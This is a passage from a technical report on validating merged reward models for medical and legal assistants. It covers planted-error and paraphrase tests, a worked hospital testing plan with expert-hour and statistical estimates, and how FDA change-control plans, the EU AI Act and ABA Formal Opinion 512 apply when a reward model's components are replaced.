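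Misreported clinical values were the hardest faults for the judges, with a Δ of 0.45. In an exploratory review of 40 verdicts that had passed a record as safe, the judges acknowledged in nine explanations that a reported value contradicted the patient's record, but didn't count the mistake against the agent. A scoring head gives no explanation, so a developer would have to discover this failure from the scores alone.

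Rubrics can also miss planted errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, added single errors of 13 kinds to medical answers and scored both versions with existing rubrics. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original's win rate over its altered copy was 0.599, counting ties as half a win, where chance is 0.5. Clinicians strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change a patient's care, but these were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, and a rubric can check a dose only if its author included it.

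Farrow and colleagues also show how to produce altered answers automatically. Two models identify which kinds of error could apply to an answer, and another inserts one. A program then checks that nothing else has changed, and a further model checks that the error is present and could affect care. Experts still have to review the results, because otherwise a developer might penalise a judge for ignoring edits that don't matter. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and considered the error serious enough to change diagnosis or management in 80.3% of reviews.

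A reward model with a scoring head needs a slightly different test, because almost any edit will change its score a little. Suppose a safe answer to the cold-medicine question scores 1.5, and harmless rewordings of it score between 1.3 and 1.6. A copy that leaves out "not" scores 1.4. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a success, but a harmless rewording can lower the score just as much. The developer could measure how much the score changes under many harmless edits, then require each dangerous edit to lower it by more than 95% of the harmless edits do. This rule is an inference from the published tests, which use verdicts and rubric scores.

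A separate test should check whether scores depend on answer length. MedJUDGE proposes a correlation of less than 0.2 between score and length among answers of similar quality, as a starting point that needs calibration on real clinical tasks. It also calls for test cases that differ only in the patient's race, gender or social position. The gap between the scores of the safe and unsafe cold-medicine answers should stay the same when only the patient's name changes, though it may need to change if the patient is pregnant.

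In law, a tester could edit an answer by replacing a statute with a repealed one, changing a limitation period, or swapping a real case for an invented one with a plausible name. Editing the question may reveal the most. If changing a contract's date from 2022 to 2019 brings it under the old law, the judge should switch its preference from the answer based on the new law to the one based on the old. A judge that has only learned to favour recent statutes will still prefer the answer based on the new law.

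If harmless edits change the score too much, training can help. *reWordBench* (2025) added a penalty to a reward model's loss, proportional to the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The resulting models were also more robust to other kinds of transformation. To apply this to a merged judge, the developer would have to train it and then repeat the other tests.

### Testing general safety and the policy's answers

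The merged judge should be tested again on the general safety tests that its parent passed. These tests already have labels, so they don't require doctors or lawyers, but they do require many response pairs. If merging changes the judge from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 5% of pairs, measuring the change in accuracy to within one point takes about 1,900 pairs. A drop like DogeRM's would be easy to miss with fewer.

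Accuracy on pairs isn't enough to approve a judge for training. MedJUDGE proposes that a Tier C system of judges should be wrong less than 5% of the time. The invented judge that overrated dangerous answers about cold medicine would meet that limit, since it was wrong on 3.9% of random pairs. But when it was used to pick the best of 16 answers, it picked a dangerous one 28% of the time.

The developer should run best-of-N at several values of N, then run a short reinforcement learning trial that saves copies of the policy along the way. Experts should grade the answers without knowing which policy produced them. They should rate danger separately from overall quality, since they may prefer answers that are less safe. They should also check the highest-scoring answers, since a judge's worst mistakes are often among them.

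A trial can easily find frequent failures. If 28% of answers are dangerous, ten independent answers will include at least one dangerous answer about 96% of the time. If only 1% are dangerous, it takes about 300 answers to have the same chance of finding one, so the trial can't be very small.

### Retesting after a change

MedJUDGE calls for locked model versions, a full retest before any update, regular recalibration against current guidelines, and a fixed set of "sentinel" cases that trigger an alert if performance changes by more than 5%. None of the 49 studies in its review checked whether a judge stayed reliable over time.

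One advantage of running a merged judge on a hospital's own computers is that its weights can't change without the hospital's knowledge, as a hosted model's may. A sentinel alert on a local model would usually mean a wrong file or a software change. The sentinel cases wouldn't detect a change in a guideline, because their labels would be out of date too, so someone has to review the labels whenever the rules change.

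The developer should rerun all the tests after replacing the medical model or the general judge, or changing λ. The developer should also keep some test pairs in reserve. If the developer adjusts the merge over several rounds to pass the same tests, a good result may only show that the merge has been tuned to them.

### A medical plan with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to train a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. It has already chosen λ with a separate set of labelled pairs. The plan assumes that a physician takes 30 minutes to judge a pair, as in the *ProMedical* study, and 10 minutes to grade one answer, and that a pharmacist takes 5 minutes to check an altered answer. Two physicians judge every pair, and a third joins when they disagree. The plan assumes they disagree 22.5% of the time, the rate on HealthBench.

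| Work | Cases | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers, each original with one dangerous and one harmless copy | 300 originals | 50 hours |
| Test pairs, each from a different question | 600 pairs | 668 hours |
| Grading answers from three policies to 300 questions, two physicians each | 900 answers | 300 hours |
| Total | | 1,018 hours |

The hospital runs the altered answers first because they take the fewest resources to test. They include 100 with a tenfold dose, 100 with a missing negation and 100 with a missing warning. The first merged judge doesn't lower its score enough for six of the overdoses, so the hospital stops the tests and tries a smaller λ. It also adds a program that compares each dose with a table of maximum doses. Ghafouri's results support this kind of combination, because adding a rule-based checker to a majority vote of judges raised detection from 87% to 97%.

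The revised system misses none of the 300 new altered answers, so its overall miss rate for edits like these is at most about 1%. For overdoses alone, the bound is 3%, because only 100 of the cases were overdoses.

On the 600 pairs, the merged judge is right 81% of the time and its general parent 77%. The merged judge alone is right on 48 pairs, and the parent alone on 24. With b and c for these two counts, the 95% margin on the difference is

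1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which gives 2.8 points. The merge has therefore improved accuracy by 4.0 ± 2.8 points. Testing the judges on separate sets of 600 pairs would have given a margin of about 4.6 points, too wide to confirm the gain.

The hospital divided the pairs equally among four topics. On drug interactions, only the merged judge is right on 20 of 150 pairs and only the parent is right on 6, a gain of 9.3 ± 6.5 points. On children's doses, the counts are 8 and 10, a change of −1.3 ± 5.5 points. The medical model seems to have helped with interactions, but there is no sign that it helped with children's doses. A large general judge with reference answers scores 88% overall, so the hospital gives up seven points of accuracy by keeping a small judge in-house.

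Finally, the physicians grade answers from the original policy, from best-of-16 and from a briefly trained policy. They prefer the best-of-16 answers to the original ones on most questions, but rate 9 of the 300 as dangerous, compared with 3 from the original policy. If no question produced a dangerous answer from both, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The hospital should still grade more answers before it trains the policy any further, because 300 questions may be too few to show a real difference. The same rates on 600 questions would give 18 against 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

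Even a test that found no dangerous answers would leave a lot unproven. To show that fewer than 0.1% of answers are dangerous, two physicians would have to grade about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones, which would take 1,000 hours for one policy. The plan also doesn't meet MedJUDGE's standards for Tier C systems, which include specialist panels from several institutions and tests in real clinical settings.

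### Does testing use up the labour that merging saves?

Merging saves nearly all the expert labour of training a judge, even though testing the merged judge thoroughly takes 1,018 hours. Labelling 50,000 training pairs at the same pace would take 25,000 hours, and the finished judge would still need testing.

Merging saves little or no labelling compared with training an adapter, because choosing λ and training an adapter each take a few hundred labels, and both judges would then need the same tests. An organisation that can afford to validate a merged judge can therefore usually afford to train an adapter too. It should test both, since it can use the same 600 labelled pairs for each.

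Another language model can't do all the work of testing a merged judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* concludes that automated judges should complement clinical experts, not replace them, and a model that shares the merged judge's blind spots would approve its mistakes. But models can draft the altered answers, search for suspicious ones and rerun the general safety tests. In the hospital's plan, the first merged judge failed after at most 50 hours of expert time, before any physician had labelled a test pair.

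Most of the labels also remain useful. If a guideline change affects 60 of the 600 pairs, relabelling them would take about 67 hours. Grading a newly trained policy's answers to 300 questions would take another 100 hours each time, because the answers would be new. A hospital that expected to replace its medical model every few months would have to plan for this work as part of merging, or use the judge only where a clinician reads every answer before a patient does.

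## What do regulators and professional rules require?

Regulators and professional bodies mostly make rules for the product that a patient, clinician, lawyer or court uses. These rules affect a reward model indirectly, through what the developer must record and test about the finished product.

The definition of a medical device in US law includes the device's components, so a reward model that runs inside a medical product is easier to bring under the rules than one used only in training. In best-of-N, the reward model is part of the product, so replacing it changes the product at once. A reward model used for reinforcement learning stays with the developer after training.

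### When is a medical assistant a device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the exemption, which has four conditions:

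1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

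An assistant that makes recommendations to patients fails the third condition. The hospital's chatbot for questions about medicines would therefore probably be a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software. A version that warned pharmacists about drug interactions could be exempt, because the FDA gives such warnings as an example of what meets the third condition.

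Urgency can also rule out the exemption, because a professional who has to act immediately has no time to review the software's reasoning. The FDA intends to oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few routine measurements.

A developer who used a merged judge could have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, which data it relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. A developer who downloaded the medical model may not know what data it was trained on. The FDA accepts other approaches if they let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so an assistant that quoted the relevant guideline with each answer might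 be more likely to meet the condition.

If a clinicians' assistant meets all four conditions, the developer can replace the medical part of its reward model without asking the FDA, as long as the new version of the assistant still meets them.

### Could a new medical model be a planned change?

A device developer must normally file a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

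The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition (2025) keeps these three parts. It also covers when a change still needs a new submission, according to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

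Replacing a reward model's medical component seems to be a change that a plan could cover. In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks which parts of the software the developer will modify during retraining, and gives loss functions and optimisation criteria as examples. A reward model supplies the quantity that reinforcement learning optimises, so it arguably belongs on that list. The FDA also considers retraining on new data to improve performance a suitable change, if the patient population and the type of input stay the same.

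The plan has to be specific, so "we may improve the reward model" would not be enough. A stronger plan might name the base model, limit the merging weight λ to a range, make a new national guideline the trigger for the replacement, and set pass marks for the retrained assistant. If each hospital gets its own merge, the plan should list the local conditions that justify the differences.

The data requirements are harder to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain how all the data used to train, tune and test the original and later versions are related. Test data should be independent of the rest and generally come from different sites. The labelled pairs used to choose λ are "tuning data" in the FDA's terms, so they can't also serve as test data. A supplier that downloads a medical model can't show that the model's training data excluded the test questions unless the publisher kept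 good records. The FDA's six worked examples don't show whether the agency would accept such a model, because none involves a language model or an AI model imported from another developer.

Two of these examples show how easily a planned change can fall outside its plan. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.

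For a medicines assistant, the reference standard might be physicians' labels under a particular guideline, some of which have to change when the guideline does. A developer could prepare for this by defining the standard as a procedure instead of a fixed set of answers. For example, two physicians could apply the national guideline in force on the day of the test. The FDA asks developers to describe any difference between the original standard and the one used for an update, but it's unclear whether the agency would accept a standard defined this way.

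In the other example, a manufacturer retrains ultrasound software and wants to advertise better performance in a subset of children. Children were already among the intended patients, but the plan didn't cover this claim, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. Similarly, if a new medical model happened to improve an assistant's answers about children's doses, the supplier couldn't simply add that claim to the label.

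The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, but developers have to follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or go to court. Experience with these plans is limited so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices weren't using them.

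### What will the EU's AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A chatbot that gives only general health information may not be a device.

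A separate list of high-risk uses covers legal software that helps a court, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A tool that helps a judge choose a sentence would normally be high-risk, but one that helps a defence lawyer predict the sentence would not. Most private legal work, including contract review and advice to clients, would also fall outside the list. A company that sold one assistant to both law firms and courts would have to meet the high-risk duties for the courts' version.

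After a postponement in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU medical device law already applies.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, test for accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. They must also keep technical documentation for ten years. The documentation requirement is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering reward models, because providers must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how they used or modified third-party pre-trained models. A provider that trained an assistant against a composed reward model could hardly meet either requirement without describing the reward model and its medical component.

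A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Describing a replacement in advance therefore helps, as it does in the United States. The Act also specifically exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. That exemption may not cover an assistant that a supplier occasionally retrains in-house, but the general definition still excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment.

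Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a supplier sold its assistant before August 2028 and replaced the medical model afterwards, the assistant might therefore lose its exemption.

### What must lawyers check?

The rules for lawyers apply to the person using the assistant. In the United States, the main national statement is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 from July 2024. It interprets the association's model rules and is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

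Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in AI. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants a tool to summarize many contracts could first compare its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves. If those summaries were accurate, the lawyer wouldn't necessarily have to read all the remaining contracts.

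This makes changes to a reward model important to lawyers, even though they never see it. Suppose a firm checks 50 summaries in March, and in June the vendor replaces the legal component of its reward model and retrains the assistant. The firm's test results then apply to a product it no longer uses. Under the opinion, lawyers should keep up with changes in their tools, but the opinion can't oblige a vendor to announce them. A firm could ask for a contract that requires notice of retraining, and repeat its test after each notice.

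Lawyers who file documents in court must check the citations and correct false statements, whatever tool produced them. In England and Wales, the High Court similarly held in *Ayinde*, a June 2025 ruling on fake citations, that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. A better reward model might reduce the number of invented cases, but it wouldn't remove this duty.

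Confidentiality affects firms that want to train their own models. Formal Opinion 512 calls for a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the client's case into a tool that learns from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A firm that trained a reward model on lawyers' choices between drafts for real clients would probably face the same issue.

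### A supplier replaces its medical model

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines and is regulated as a medical device in the United States and the EU. The supplier trained the assistant using a reward model made by merging a general judge with a medical model. After a national guideline changes, the supplier merges in a newer medical model and retrains the assistant.

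If the FDA has authorised a plan that covers this change, the supplier can follow the plan's protocol. The FDA recommends testing the retrained assistant against both the original version and the most recent one. Suppose the plan requires the 95% interval to rule out a fall in accuracy of more than 2 percentage points. The supplier gives all three versions the same 1,000 unseen questions. The original gets 900 right, the most recent version 920 and the retrained assistant 910.

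The retrained assistant is right on 50 questions that the original got wrong, and wrong on 40 that the original got right. This is a gain of 1.0 ± 1.9 points, so it passes. Against the most recent version, the counts are 30 and 40, a change of −1.0 ± 1.6 points. A fall of 2.6 points is still plausible, so it fails this comparison.

The plan therefore has to say in advance whether an update will be judged against the previous version or the original. Accuracy could fall a little at every update if the supplier compares each version only with the one before, while comparing only with the original could allow an update to lose the gains from earlier ones. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the margin applies to the comparison with the original device.

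If the retrained assistant fails and the supplier can't fix the problem, the supplier should record the failure and keep the old version in use. If the assistant passes, the supplier updates the label, tells users what has changed and monitors the results. Without an authorised plan, the supplier would probably need to make a new submission before releasing the retrained assistant.

The table compares the requirements. The last row imagines a similar change to a law firm's assistant.

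| Rules | Records | Retests | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with an authorised plan | The change, the data, the test results (including failures) and the updated label | The whole assistant, as the plan specifies | Would the FDA accept a model from another developer as a planned change? |
| FDA, without a plan | A new submission, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Evidence that the changed device is safe and effective | How large must a change in a language model's answers be to count? |
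| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Updated technical documentation, including third-party models and signed test reports | Tests against the Act's requirements, and a new assessment after a substantial modification | When does retraining against a new reward model count as substantial? |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | No set list | The lawyer's own checks, in proportion to the task | How would the lawyer learn of the change? |

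The supplier would also have to find out whether EU device law requires the outside body to review the change before release.

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for the reward model or requires a separate test of it. The supplier could therefore meet the FDA's criteria without checking whether the new medical model had improved the judge. This is partly reasonable, since patients see only the assistant's answers. But a judge's rare mistakes can become common in a policy trained against it, and a test of 1,000 ordinary questions may include few that reveal them. If the assistant failed, the supplier would also need separate results for the reward model to tell whether the new medical model, the merge or the retraining was at fault.
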